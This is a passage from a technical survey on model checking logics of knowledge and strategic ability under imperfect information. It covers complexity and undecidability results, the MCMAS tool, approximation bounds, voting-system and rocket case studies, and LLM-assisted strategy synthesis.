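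Adding knowledge operators to the fixpoint language does not solve the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus*, Dima, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) prove that no formula built from "next", knowledge and fixpoints can express that a single agent with perfect recall has a uniform strategy for eventually reaching p. Any formula that is true in all models where the agent has a uniform strategy is also true in some model where only a non-uniform strategy works.

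For memoryless strategies, an algorithm can search through the strategies themselves, since a finite model has only finitely many:

1. Guess a uniform joint strategy for the group.
2. Delete every transition that the strategy rules out.
3. Use the CTL algorithm to check that the goal holds on every remaining path.

Testing one guess is quick, but there may be very many to test. Schobbens proved that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given Boolean formula can be made true by choosing values for its variables. In Jamroga's account of the proof, an agent goes through the formula's clauses one by one and declares variables true or false. It moves to the next clause once a declaration makes the current one true, and wins after the last clause. All states that concern the same variable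 look the same to the agent.

The formula x ∧ ¬x has two clauses and is never true. An agent with perfect information wins by declaring x true in the first clause and false in the second. A uniform memoryless strategy must give x the same value in both, so it makes one clause false and fails. In general, the agent has a uniform memoryless winning strategy exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

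Deciding whether a group can achieve a goal in even one step can be hard if the group has to know that its joint action works. Jamroga gives a polynomial-time algorithm for groups of one or two agents, but with three agents the problem is NP-hard. Suppose two agents have fixed their actions at the present state. At any other state that one of them considers possible, that agent must take the same action, so only the other's choice remains. With three agents, two choices may remain open at such a state, and each may also affect other states. The agents' choices constrain each other as the variables of a Boolean formula do.

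### Explicit and succinct models

These complexity results are for an explicit model, which lists every state. Designers usually write a succinct model, such as a short program or a set of formulas over Boolean variables. A model with n Boolean variables may have 2ⁿ states, so a hospital model with 30 yes-or-no facts about patients, drugs and staff can have more than a billion. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states is therefore exponential in the size of the succinct model.

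The number of strategies grows even faster. Suppose a doctor sees ten of the variables and always chooses between two treatments. She can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different observations, so she has 2¹⁰²⁴ uniform memoryless strategies, a number with 309 digits. Even a single strategy, written as a table, has a number of rows exponential in the number of variables she sees.

He and colleagues work out how much harder succinct models make the problem. Their results use these complexity classes:

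- P: an algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a strategy, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- Δ₂P: an algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time if it can also put questions in NP to an "oracle" that answers each in one step.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory is enough.
- EXPTIME: exponential time is enough.
- NEXP: like NP, but the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
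- P^NEXP: like Δ₂P, but the oracle answers questions in NEXP.
- AEXP(poly): exponential time is enough for an algorithm that can alternate between "there is a choice" and "for every choice" a polynomial number of times.

The first row of the table covers perfect information, and the others cover uniform memoryless strategies. Except where the table gives a range, each problem is complete for its class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class.

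| What the designer checks | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| ATL with perfect information | P | EXPTIME |
| One-step ability, objective | P | PSPACE |
| One-step ability, subjective | between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL, objective or subjective | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL*, objective or subjective | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Epistemic Strategy Logic | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

ATL needs an oracle because its formulas can combine claims about what groups can do with claims about what they cannot. A strategy certifies that a group can do something, but there may be no such certificate that it cannot. The algorithm therefore queries the oracle about the innermost modality at every state, records both the yes and no answers, and uses them when it queries the oracle about the next modality out.

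Strategy Logic formulas can have the form "there is a strategy x such that for every strategy y there is a strategy z". Each quantifier adds another choice of strategy. In a succinct model the strategies may be exponentially long, which leads to the complexity class AEXP(poly).

For one-step goals in a succinct model, objective ability is much easier to check than subjective ability. Objective ability depends only on the group's actions at the actual state, while subjective ability also depends on the states that the members consider possible, and there may be exponentially many of these. Another member may observe something different at each of them, so the strategy must specify an action for each observation.

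The P^NEXP result for objective ability corrects a 2015 claim by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su that checking ATL and ATL* on succinct models is NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both parts of the proof. The argument for NEXP-hardness used a one-step formula about objective ability, which needs only polynomial memory to check. The argument for membership in NEXP used an algorithm that alternates between existential and universal choices, which establishes only the weaker bound AEXP(poly).

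On succinct models, ATL* is in the same complexity class as ATL. He and colleagues suggest that the gap between them on explicit models may help explain why the model checker MCMAS supports ATL but not ATL*. They propose investigating whether the succinct-model result could lead to an efficient extension of the tool. The table gives only worst-case figures, though, so two problems in the same class may behave quite differently on the models designers actually write.

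### One agent with perfect recall

With perfect recall there are infinitely many histories, so an algorithm cannot search through all strategies. But for a single agent, it can use the idea behind the earlier construction for teams and build a new game whose states are the sets of states the agent considers possible. The agent always knows the current state of this new game, so the backward algorithm works again.

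At the bedside, the doctor starts with the set {A, B}. If she tests, the set becomes {RA} or {RB}, and when she returns it becomes {A} or {B}. For ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured, the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

- It starts with {Cured}.
- Round 1 adds {A} and {B}, where she knows which treatment to give.
- Round 2 adds {RA} and {RB}, from which she can return.
- Round 3 adds {A, B}, because both possible results of testing are already in the collection.

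The three rounds correspond to the three steps of her plan. Treating at once does not put {A, B} into the collection, because either treatment may lead to {Harmed}.

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so this method can take exponential time. Jamroga reports that the problem for one agent is EXPTIME-complete.

The method needs an extra step if the agent cannot see whether it has reached its goal. Suppose both treatments were harmless and the doctor could not tell whether the patient had recovered. She could give treat-A and then treat-B. This would cure disease A after one step and disease B after two, but she would not know which had happened. The algorithm therefore has to record, for each state she considers possible, whether the goal was reached on the way to that state. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect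 Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010) includes this kind of record in its algorithm.

### Why groups with perfect recall are undecidable

With two agents, tracking a set of possible states for each is no longer enough, because agent 1's best action may depend on what agent 2 will do, which depends on what agent 2 has seen. Agent 2's action may in turn depend on what agent 1 has seen, and so on. Each level of this reasoning can matter, and in a game without a time limit there may be infinitely many levels.

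When they introduced ATL, Alur and colleagues stated that the problem was undecidable, citing unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a full proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with a tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step, the machine writes a symbol, changes its internal state and moves the head one cell left or right. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

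Dima and Ţiplea convert any Turing machine into a model with three agents such that this formula is true exactly when the machine never halts:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok

An algorithm that could check this formula in every model would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The construction spreads the tape across many possible runs, because a finite model cannot store a tape of unlimited length in one state. Agent 3's choices determine which cell, or which separator between two cells, a run represents. Together, all the runs at a given moment represent the whole tape. Agents 1 and 2 must act correctly in every run, because their strategy has to work whatever agent 3 does.

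The agents' partial observation connects neighbouring runs. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the separator to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell a separator from the cell to its right. Suppose that the head is at cell 2, where the machine replaces 0 by 1, changes from state q to q′ and moves right. The model simulates this in two steps:

| Run | Before | After agent 1 announces the move | After agent 2 announces the move |
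|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0, with the head here in state q | 1 | 1 |
| Separator | empty | "q to q′, right" | empty |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, with the head here in state q′ |

In the run for cell 2, agent 1 must announce the machine's move, since any other action leads to an error state where ok is false. The separator's run looks the same to agent 1, so a uniform strategy makes the same announcement there, and the separator records the move. Agent 2 then must announce the move in the separator's run. The run for cell 3 looks the same to agent 2, so it announces the move there too, and the head arrives at cell 3. For a move to the left, the agents swap roles.

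If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 can simulate it forever and ok stays true. If it halts, no announcement is correct at the head's last position, so some run reaches the error state.

The formula has a single modality and no knowledge operators, so the difficulty does not come from complicated requirements. The strategies the agents need are also computable, since to play correctly they only have to work out what the machine does next. The proof covers both objective and subjective ability, but it depends on G. Formulas whose only temporal operator is X remain decidable, because memory makes no difference to them.

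### Restrictions that restore decidability

In the Turing machine construction, information passes from agent 1 to agent 2 and back along an ever longer chain of runs. Each of the following restrictions prevents this in a different way.

**Pooled knowledge.** Dima and colleagues let a group act through a "virtual supervisor", which receives all the members' observations and tells each member what to do. Such a group behaves like a single agent, so an algorithm can again track one set of possible states. The supervisor passes on only instructions. If the members shared their observations with each other, they would keep this information when they later pursued other goals in other groups.

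This makes the modality easier to check but also changes its meaning. In the earlier card game, for example, the two robots can guarantee a win on every deal only with a supervisor that sees both cards. A designer can therefore rely on a positive result only if the real system has a channel that serves the same function as the supervisor.

Information is **hierarchical** when the agents can be ordered so that each one sees everything the next one sees. For example, a nurse might see the patient's chart, and the doctor both the chart and the laboratory results. The doctor then knows everything the nurse has observed, so if she also knows the nurse's strategy, she can predict the nurse's actions. The tape construction fails here because it needs each agent to see something the other does not.

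Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove a general theorem that transfers decidability results for classes of games to model checking ATL\*. One such class is hierarchical games. A hospital where the doctor sees only the laboratory results and the nurse sees only the chart would not be hierarchical, because neither sees everything the other sees.

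Maubert and Murano extend the approach to Strategy Logic with knowledge operators. They apply the order to the formula's strategy quantifiers, each of which must have an observation at least as fine as those of the quantifiers enclosing it. Knowledge operators also must not refer to strategies introduced outside them.

Their result applies to the uninformed semantics, in which agents do not know the strategies in play. Under the informed semantics, what an agent knows also depends on the strategies that the algorithm is still looking for. Maubert and Murano cite a proof by van der Meyden and Thomas Wilke that finding joint strategies that meet requirements about knowledge is undecidable under the informed semantics, even with hierarchical information. A designer whose agents know each other's programs therefore cannot rely on a hierarchy alone to make the problem decidable.

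**Public actions.** In some systems, agents start with private information but see every later action, as in a card game where players look at their own cards and then make all their bids aloud. Maubert and Murano credit Belardinelli and colleagues with solving the model-checking problem on such "broadcast" systems for a version of Strategy Logic with knowledge.

The restriction works because two histories can look the same only if they contain the same actions. When each combination of actions has exactly one result, such histories can differ only if they start in different states. The number of histories an agent confuses with the actual one is therefore never larger than the number of starting states. In the Turing machine construction, by contrast, agent 3 keeps making hidden choices, so the number of runs the algorithm has to compare grows without limit.

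### The cost of knowledge without strategies

Many requirements, such as "the nurse always knows when the drug is wrong", concern knowledge and time but not ability. To check such a requirement for agents with perfect recall, a model checker has to compare whole histories.

The problem is still decidable for formulas with the individual operators K_a, but nested knowledge can require an extreme amount of computation. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) attribute this to repeatedly constructing sets. To evaluate K_a φ for a φ about the present, the algorithm tracks the set of states that a considers possible. To evaluate K_b K_a φ, it must track what b considers possible about both the state and a's set. Each further change of agent adds another layer of sets.

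For a model with six states, like the doctor's, a has at most 63 non-empty sets. There are 192 ways to combine a state with a set that contains it, so b may have up to 2¹⁹² sets of such combinations, a number with 58 digits. For K_a K_b K_a φ, the exponent is a number of about that size. In general the complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. According to the lecture notes, Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov identified this increase.

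Common knowledge removes even this limit because it involves every depth of nesting. Jamroga notes that adding it to temporal logic with perfect recall makes model checking undecidable, although the logic has no strategic operators.

Repeating the knowledge operator for the same agent does not add a layer. If two histories look the same to a, then K_a φ is true after both or after neither, so a's own set is enough to determine what a knows about its own knowledge. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for formulas that are about the present and future and never nest one agent's knowledge operator inside another's, as it is for linear-time temporal logic without knowledge.

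Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, add operators for the past and time limits to this restricted logic. They prove that model checking then becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so it may need exponential memory. Their logic covers two common kinds of requirement, in which "once" means "now or at some earlier moment":

- Diagnosis: G(fault → F≤D K_a once fault). Within D steps of any fault, a knows that a fault has occurred.
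- Secrecy: G ¬K_a once secret. Agent a never knows that the secret event has occurred.

The time limit D in the diagnosis formula can affect whether a system meets the requirement. Bollig and colleagues describe a system in which every fault eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. An observer always learns of the fault eventually, yet the requirement fails for every fixed D. The logic also covers systems with several observers, at least one of which must detect each fault, because the formula places their knowledge operators side by side instead of nesting them.

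Past operators require more computation because the present state may not show what happened earlier. Suppose a doctor cures a patient, and a nurse does not know which disease the patient had. The model is in the state Cured whichever disease it was, so the set {Cured} is not enough to determine whether the nurse knows that the patient had disease A. The algorithm has to track pairs of a state and a fact about the past, here "Cured, had disease A" and "Cured, had disease B". A longer formula may require storing many such facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

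Bollig and colleagues prove that this much computation is unavoidable in the worst case by using a puzzle in which a grid must be covered with coloured tiles so that touching edges match. Each row has 2ᵐ cells, and a run lists the tiles row by row. The cell above a given one therefore comes 2ᵐ cells later in the list, which is too far to count step by step in a short formula.

The proof gets around this with two hidden marks that may appear on any two cells. The agent sees the tiles but not the marks, so it considers every placement possible. The formula requires the agent to know that if one mark is on a cell and the other is on the cell directly above, the two tiles match. This one statement covers every vertical pair in the grid. The proof uses one agent, one knowledge operator and no time limits, so a designer cannot avoid the worst case just by leaving time limits out.

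These results assume that time passes in whole steps. If events can happen at any real-valued time and the observer sees the exact time of each observation, checking the secrecy requirement is undecidable even for a single observer.

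## How model checkers work and what they have verified

Complexity results describe the worst case, so a tool may still be able to check a model of a particular hospital or election. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) describe MCMAS, an open-source model checker for formulas about time, knowledge and ability.

### One check from input to verdict

MCMAS reads a succinct model written in a language called ISPL. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), an ISPL program gives the following for each agent:

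- its local states;
- its actions;
- a protocol, which determines the actions available in each local state;
- rules for its next local state after each combination of all the agents' actions.

The program also defines the basic propositions and lists the formulas to check. In the doctor's case, a designer could write one agent for the doctor and an environment agent that stores the disease. MCMAS uses the doctor's local states to compute which states she cannot tell apart, so the designer does not have to list them.

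MCMAS works with sets of states, which it represents as Boolean formulas. The doctor's six states can be encoded with three variables x, y and z, for example as A = 000, B = 001, RA = 010, RB = 011, Cured = 100 and Harmed = 101. The set {A, B} is then ¬x ∧ ¬y, and the set of all states where the patient is still sick is ¬x. The tool stores each formula as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and merges identical parts. The diagram for ¬x tests only x, and in a model with 31 variables the same diagram would represent more than a billion states.

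The check then has four steps:

1. Build a diagram for the transitions, which relates the variables' present values to their next values.
2. Start from the initial states and add successors until no new states appear. This gives the reachable states.
3. Work out the set of reachable states where each subformula is true, from the innermost outward.
4. Report "true" if the set for the whole formula contains the initial states.

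For K_d sick-A, the tool first finds the states where sick-A is false, which are B, RB, Cured and Harmed. It then adds every state that the doctor cannot distinguish from one of these, in this case A. Only RA remains, so K_d sick-A is true only there. For ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured with perfect information, the tool runs the previous section's backward algorithm on diagrams.

The designer has to make both A and B initial states, or the tool will leave out B as unreachable.

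A model checker can return evidence with its verdict. If the designer asks whether ∀G ¬harmed is true, a path from A to Harmed is a counterexample. For a true ability formula, the evidence is a strategy. A false ability formula has no such simple evidence, because each possible strategy may fail on a different path.

*MCMAS-SLK* (2014) extends MCMAS to Strategy Logic. The model checker MCK, which was used to find the faster consensus protocols described earlier, is mainly for checking what agents know. STV checks strategic ability under partial observation, and *STV+Reductions* (2023) adds ways of shrinking the model.

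### Searching for uniform strategies

MCMAS has options for uniform strategies, but its developers focused mainly on perfect information. Trying uniform strategies one by one soon takes too long, even on small models.

*Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2015) collects results for a game called Castles. Each worker belongs to one of three castles and can defend it, attack another castle or do nothing. The question was whether the workers of two castles can together defeat the third. MCMAS needed 72 seconds with three workers and reached the two-hour limit with four. SMC, a tool built to search for uniform strategies, reached the limit in both cases.

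The same paper also reports results for the backward algorithm with uniform choices required only one step at a time. The algorithm took a few hundredths of a second on both models, but it can wrongly report a formula as true or as false because the fixpoint laws fail for uniform strategies.

### Bounding the answer from both sides

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) replaces this unreliable shortcut with two formulas that are easier to check than the original. The upper bound is true whenever the original is true, and the lower bound is true only if the original is true. If the two bounds have the same truth value, the original has that value too.

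The formula being approximated expresses subjective ability with memoryless strategies. For a single agent a and the goal F φ, its upper bound is K_a⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ evaluated under perfect information. If the agent cannot guarantee the goal from some state it considers possible, even with perfect information, it has no uniform strategy that works from all the states it considers possible.

The lower bound needs a stricter version of the backward algorithm:

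1. Start with the states where a knows φ.
2. Consider each class of states that look the same to a. Add the whole class if a single action, repeated for as long as the system stays in the class, is sure to lead from every state in it into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The algorithm assigns one action to each class and never changes it, so the choices form a uniform strategy. The repetition in step 2 matters when an agent cannot see its own progress. Suppose a doctor cannot tell whether an illness is severe or mild. One dose makes a severe case mild and cures a mild one. If a single dose had to lead from both states into the set, the algorithm would miss the plan of giving the drug until the patient recovers.

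The table applies both bounds to ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured in versions of the doctor's model.

| Version and state | Lower bound | Exact answer | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results go on a chart; no result yet | true | true | true |
| No chart, disease B has no cure; state A | false | false | false |
| Original model; state A | false | false | true |
| Original model; state RA | false | true | true |

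With the chart, the algorithm first adds the bedside states where the chart shows a result, then the two laboratory states, and then the two bedside states with no result. Without the chart, it stops at once, because no single action at the bedside works for both diseases.

In each of the last two rows the two bounds disagree, and both rows have the same pair of bounds although their exact answers differ. At RA the doctor has a strategy that works, but it takes her back through state A, where she loses the ability, so the lower bound cannot confirm it. Jamroga and colleagues prove that the lower bound fails to confirm an ability whenever every successful strategy passes through a state like this, where the agent has lost information that the strategy itself implied. The same problem makes the bounds useless for Castles, whose workers forget their own earlier actions.

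For groups, the classes in step 2 are larger. One member's uncertainty overlaps with another's, so the joint strategy has to work in every state connected by the chains that define common knowledge. The time to compute both bounds for a single agent grows only in proportion to the sizes of the model and formula, but the problem can again be NP-hard for groups.

### Coercers and card players

Jamroga and colleagues tested the bounds on a voting model and on the card game bridge. In the voting model, each voter chooses between two candidates and then either gives the coercer proof of the vote or refuses. The coercer either punishes the voter or does not. One formula is true if the coercer can ensure that every voter who finishes unpunished has voted for candidate 1.

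With four voters, the model had 50,625 states. The lower bound took 23 seconds and the upper bound less than one, and both were true. MCMAS gave the exact answer in 15 seconds for two voters but did not finish within 48 hours for three. It was much faster when no strategy existed, taking 0.12 seconds with four voters to establish that a voter cannot be sure of both avoiding candidate 1 and escaping punishment.

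The positive verdict applies to a coercer who can punish anyone and loses nothing by doing so. He could satisfy the formula by punishing every voter, which makes the requirement on unpunished voters vacuously true, so the verdict does not show that voters will obey him.

In the bridge experiments, the declarer has to win more than half of the remaining tricks. She sees her own cards and her partner's, and remembers which cards have been played but not who played them. The table gives average times over 20 random deals, except in the last row and for the starred MCMAS time.

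| Cards per player | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | MCMAS, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 310 | 0.002 s | 0.001 s | 2.4 hours* |
| 3 | 12,626 | 0.16 s | 0.05 s | over 48 hours |
| 4 | 534,722 | 172 s | 2.6 s | over 48 hours |
| 5 (one deal) | 2,443,467 | 76 hours | 32 minutes | over 48 hours |

The bounds agreed on every deal. They agreed less often when Jamroga and colleagues made the declarer absent-minded, so that she did not see the cards on the table until the end of each trick. With three cards each, the lower bound was true for 65 per cent of deals and the upper bound for 85 per cent, so a fifth of the deals were undecided. Without the repetition in step 2, the bounds would have left 70 per cent undecided.

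The largest deck here had 20 cards, compared with 52 in a real bridge deck, and Jamroga and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds widens beyond 20 cards. For the deals it covers, a positive verdict means that the declarer has a strategy that wins however the opponents play and whichever hands they hold, as long as those hands are consistent with what she can see.

### Answers of "unknown"

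When the bounds disagree, the check gives a third answer, "unknown". *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) extends ATL* to formulas with more than two truth values, which lets a designer handle such answers systematically. For example, if a reactor cools down on every path within the first hundred steps, a check that explores only those steps can confirm that it will cool down. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

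Their logic also covers abstraction, in which the designer merges many states into one. Transitions that all the merged states have must be possible, while others only may be. A careful check gives the group only the moves it must have and gives its opponents every move they may have. If the group still succeeds, it succeeds in the full model. If it fails even when it gets every move it may have and its opponents get only the moves they must have, it fails in the full model. Otherwise, the designer has to merge fewer states. A translation turns multi-valued checks into ordinary ones that a tool such as MCMAS can run, and the computation required grows only linearly with the number of truth values.

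### Shrinking a model of ThreeBallot

In ThreeBallot, a paper voting system, each voter fills in three ballots. She marks her chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one, then keeps a copy of one ballot as a receipt. Officials publish all the ballots in random order, so she can check that the one she copied is among them. To get each candidate's total, they count the candidate's marks and subtract the number of voters.

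In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) built three models of this system. The full model includes every possible order of a voter's three ballots. The second sorts each voter's ballots into a fixed order. The third publishes only the number of marks for each candidate.

They then proved that the models are bisimilar for the attacker. This means we can pair their states so that paired states agree on who voted for whom, the attacker's uncertainty is the same in both, and each uniform strategy for the attacker in one model has a counterpart in the other that leads to paired states. The same ATL* formulas about the attacker and the votes are then true in all three models, so we only need to check the smallest. The table shows how long MCMAS took to check whether the attacker ever learns a vote in an election with two candidates.

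| Voters | Full model | Sorted ballots | Counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 s (5.9 million states) | 0.9 s (290,000) | 0.1 s (6,300) |
| 3 | 14 s (29 billion) | 8.3 s (310 million) | 0.5 s (93,000) |
| 4 | 440 s (170 trillion) | 323 s (400 billion) | 1.3 s (7.8 million) |

When the model kept only counts, MCMAS could handle nine voters in 140 seconds. But reducing the number of states did not always make checking faster. In a test of coercion resistance with two voters and four candidates, the full model took about an hour, while the model with sorted ballots reached the two-hour limit. Belardinelli and colleagues think sorting made the decision diagrams larger, even though they represented fewer states.

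MCMAS also sometimes crashed or gave inconsistent results when run with its options for uniform strategies, so for some models Belardinelli and colleagues gave the attacker perfect-information strategies instead. If the attacker cannot succeed with these, he cannot succeed with uniform strategies either, because every uniform strategy is also a perfect-information strategy.

The verdicts are less informative about ThreeBallot itself, because the models omit the receipt, which a coercer would most want to see, and the attacker is an ordinary voter who follows the rules. The printed formula for coercion is also faulty. It gives the attacker the goal F((published ∧ voted) → he knows the vote), which is already true at the start because nobody has voted. With G in place of F, it would express the intended goal. Belardinelli and colleagues report that the formula came out false, so they presumably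 checked a different version.

The correctness of a reduction also depends on the theorem behind it. Belardinelli and colleagues found that the definition of bisimulation in an earlier version of their paper did not preserve ATL formulas, and corrected it. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether two models are bisimilar when agents have perfect recall. A designer who wants to shrink such a model may therefore have to prove by hand that the smaller model is bisimilar to the original.

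### A rocket that can switch off its engine

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses STV to study Perun, an 11.5-metre rocket that carries experiments to the edge of space. At each time step, the rocket either continues or disengages its engine. A state is "good" if the rocket's position, speed and orientation are close enough to the planned flight.

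They built three models from test flights and a simulator:

- Model A has several possible next states but no probabilities.
- Model B adds probabilities, estimated by counting how often each transition occurs in the data.
- Model C also rounds the sensor readings to whole numbers, so the rocket cannot tell some states apart.

The formulas for models B and C require the rocket to have a strategy that succeeds with at least a given probability. The table shows the verdicts for model B with this threshold set to 0.5.

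| Time step | States | Finishes in a good state | Always in a good state once disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true | true |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | false | false |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | false | true |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | no answer in 4 hours | false |

The last column changes with each finer time step. The rocket is the same in each row, so the result at this threshold depends on how the designers divided up time. At the other two thresholds, the result for the second requirement stayed the same, true at 0.25 and false at 0.9. In model C, both requirements were true only at 0.25, and the first again had no answer at the finest time step.

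A third requirement, that the rocket finish either in a good state or with its engine disengaged, was true in model B even at 0.9. But any flight that ends with the engine disengaged satisfies this requirement, wherever the rocket comes down.

All three requirements were true at every time step in model A, which is hard to reconcile with model B. If the two models have the same transitions, a strategy that guarantees a good finish in A should succeed with probability 1 in B. One explanation is that the rocket in A chooses among all the possible next states, including those that depend on the weather. "True" would then mean only that a good flight is possible.

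### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Finding a strategy is usually much harder than checking one, so a tool can take suggestions from an unreliable source and verify each of them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model Qwen3-32B to suggest strategies and the model checker VITAMIN to verify them. Each strategy is a list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this action", with a limit on the list's total length.

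The language model receives the game, the group, the goal and the length limit, and writes a list of rules for each member. VITAMIN checks that the rules are within the limit, use only available actions and achieve the goal whatever the other agents do. If they fail, the language model receives a description of the fault and tries again. An ordinary ATL check identifies games where no strategy of any length exists.

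Aruta and colleagues built a collection of 4,211 games, which five experts helped to design and validate, and evaluated the method on 1,411 of them. They report an accuracy of 92 per cent. The errors were of two kinds:

- In 41 games, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected.
- In 72 games, it produced no valid strategy although the ATL check had found that one might exist.

The accuracy figure excludes another 51 games, where the language model's answer was cut off at the length limit. Counting these as failures lowers accuracy to about 89 per cent. But some of the 72 may not be errors, because a game can have a winning strategy but none short enough to meet the limit.

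None of these errors lead the method to accept a bad strategy, because it accepts only strategies that VITAMIN has certified. If it finds no strategy, one may still exist unless the ATL check has ruled that out. This affects the comparison with NatSTV, an existing tool for the same problem, because NatSTV searches for a definite answer while the new method may end without one. NatSTV took about 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and ran out of time at 14 states, while the new method took about 70 seconds on 6 states and about 200 seconds on 50.

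The games have no indistinguishability relations, so the conditions in the rules can mention any fact about the state. A certified strategy for a doctor could include the rule "if the patient has disease A, perform treat-A", even if she can't tell whether the patient has disease A. The certificate therefore covers agents that can observe every fact their rules mention.

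## Limited reasoning, limited strategies and probability

Most of the formulas so far describe ideal agents, who draw every conclusion their information allows, can follow a strategy of any length, and count as able to do something only if success is certain. A real doctor may miss a diagnosis that follows from her notes, forget a long list of instructions, or have to rely on a test that is sometimes wrong.

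### Conclusions an agent has not drawn

In S5, an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. This property is called logical omniscience. If K_a φ and K_a(φ → ψ) are true, then φ and φ → ψ are true at every state that a considers possible. ψ is therefore true at all of those states too, so K_a ψ is true. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues rely on logical omniscience in their email example, where they assume that Ann and Bob are capable of "perfect reasoning".

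The usual reply is that K_a φ describes the information agent a has, not the conclusions it has drawn. On this reading, claims about what an agent does not know are still reliable. If K_d sick-A is false, the doctor cannot work out that her patient has disease A just by thinking harder. The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle also still holds, since an agent that lacks the information cannot act on it.

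The reply does not help when a designer needs to know what an agent can do with its information, as with an encrypted message. In the earlier example of a one-bit secret and a one-bit key, an eavesdropper who does not know the key lacks information, because both values of the secret fit what she sees. In one common public-key system, by contrast, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt. The public key and the encrypted message together determine the original message, since otherwise the recipient could not recover it. The original message is therefore the same in every state that looks the same to the eavesdropper, so she "knows" it, however large the primes are. A secrecy requirement of the form ∀G ¬K_e φ therefore fails for every public-key system of this kind.

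*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares four ways to describe agents with limited reasoning. One is algorithmic knowledge, which gives each agent an algorithm that takes a formula (and, in the full version, the agent's local state) and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The formula Alg_a φ means that agent a's algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when K_a φ is true and "No" only when K_a φ is false. A sound algorithm may return "?" on any input.

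Suppose the eavesdropper's algorithm tries every possible divisor up to 1,000. It returns "Yes" when asked whether 3,233 has a prime factor below 100, because 3,233 = 53 × 61. It may return "?" when asked whether a particular large prime divides a 600-digit public key, although S5 counts the eavesdropper as knowing both answers. The designer can now require ∀G ¬Alg_e φ instead of ∀G ¬K_e φ. If the algorithm is sound, any system that meets the old requirement also meets the new one.

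The new requirement covers only one algorithm, so an eavesdropper with a better one might still read the message. Halpern and Pucella also prove that if any algorithm is allowed, none of the laws of knowledge remains valid, and any finite set of formulas can be exactly what an agent knows. Soundness restores the law that whatever an agent knows is true. A sound algorithm may still return "Yes" for φ and for φ → ψ but "?" for ψ, so the designer has to run it on each formula separately.

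Another of the four approaches is awareness, where an agent explicitly knows φ only if K_a φ is true in the ordinary sense and φ is on a list of formulas the agent is aware of. For example, a doctor's test results may rule out a rare disease she has never heard of, but she does not explicitly know that her patient is free of it.

### Strategies short enough to use

ATL puts no limit on the size of a strategy. A doctor who observes ten yes-or-no facts may need a table with 1,024 rows. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano object in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (2017) that people cannot follow such strategies. If the only way to buy the right ticket from a machine is too complicated for most customers, the machine is useless to them, even though ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩F ticket is true.

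They therefore count only "natural" strategies below a given size. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. For the ticket machine, the list could be:

1. if ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected, select a ticket;
2. if ¬ticket ∧ selected, pay;
3. otherwise, do nothing.

The size is the total number of symbols in the conditions. Here it is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, with "otherwise" counted as one symbol. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k γ means that group A has a natural joint strategy of size at most k that guarantees γ. A game designer could define a game's difficulty as the smallest k for which the player can win.

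In this version, the conditions can mention facts the agent cannot see. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) fixes this by building agent a's conditions only from formulas that begin with K_a. The resulting strategy is uniform, as with Duijf and Broersen's rules of the form "if you know c, do α".

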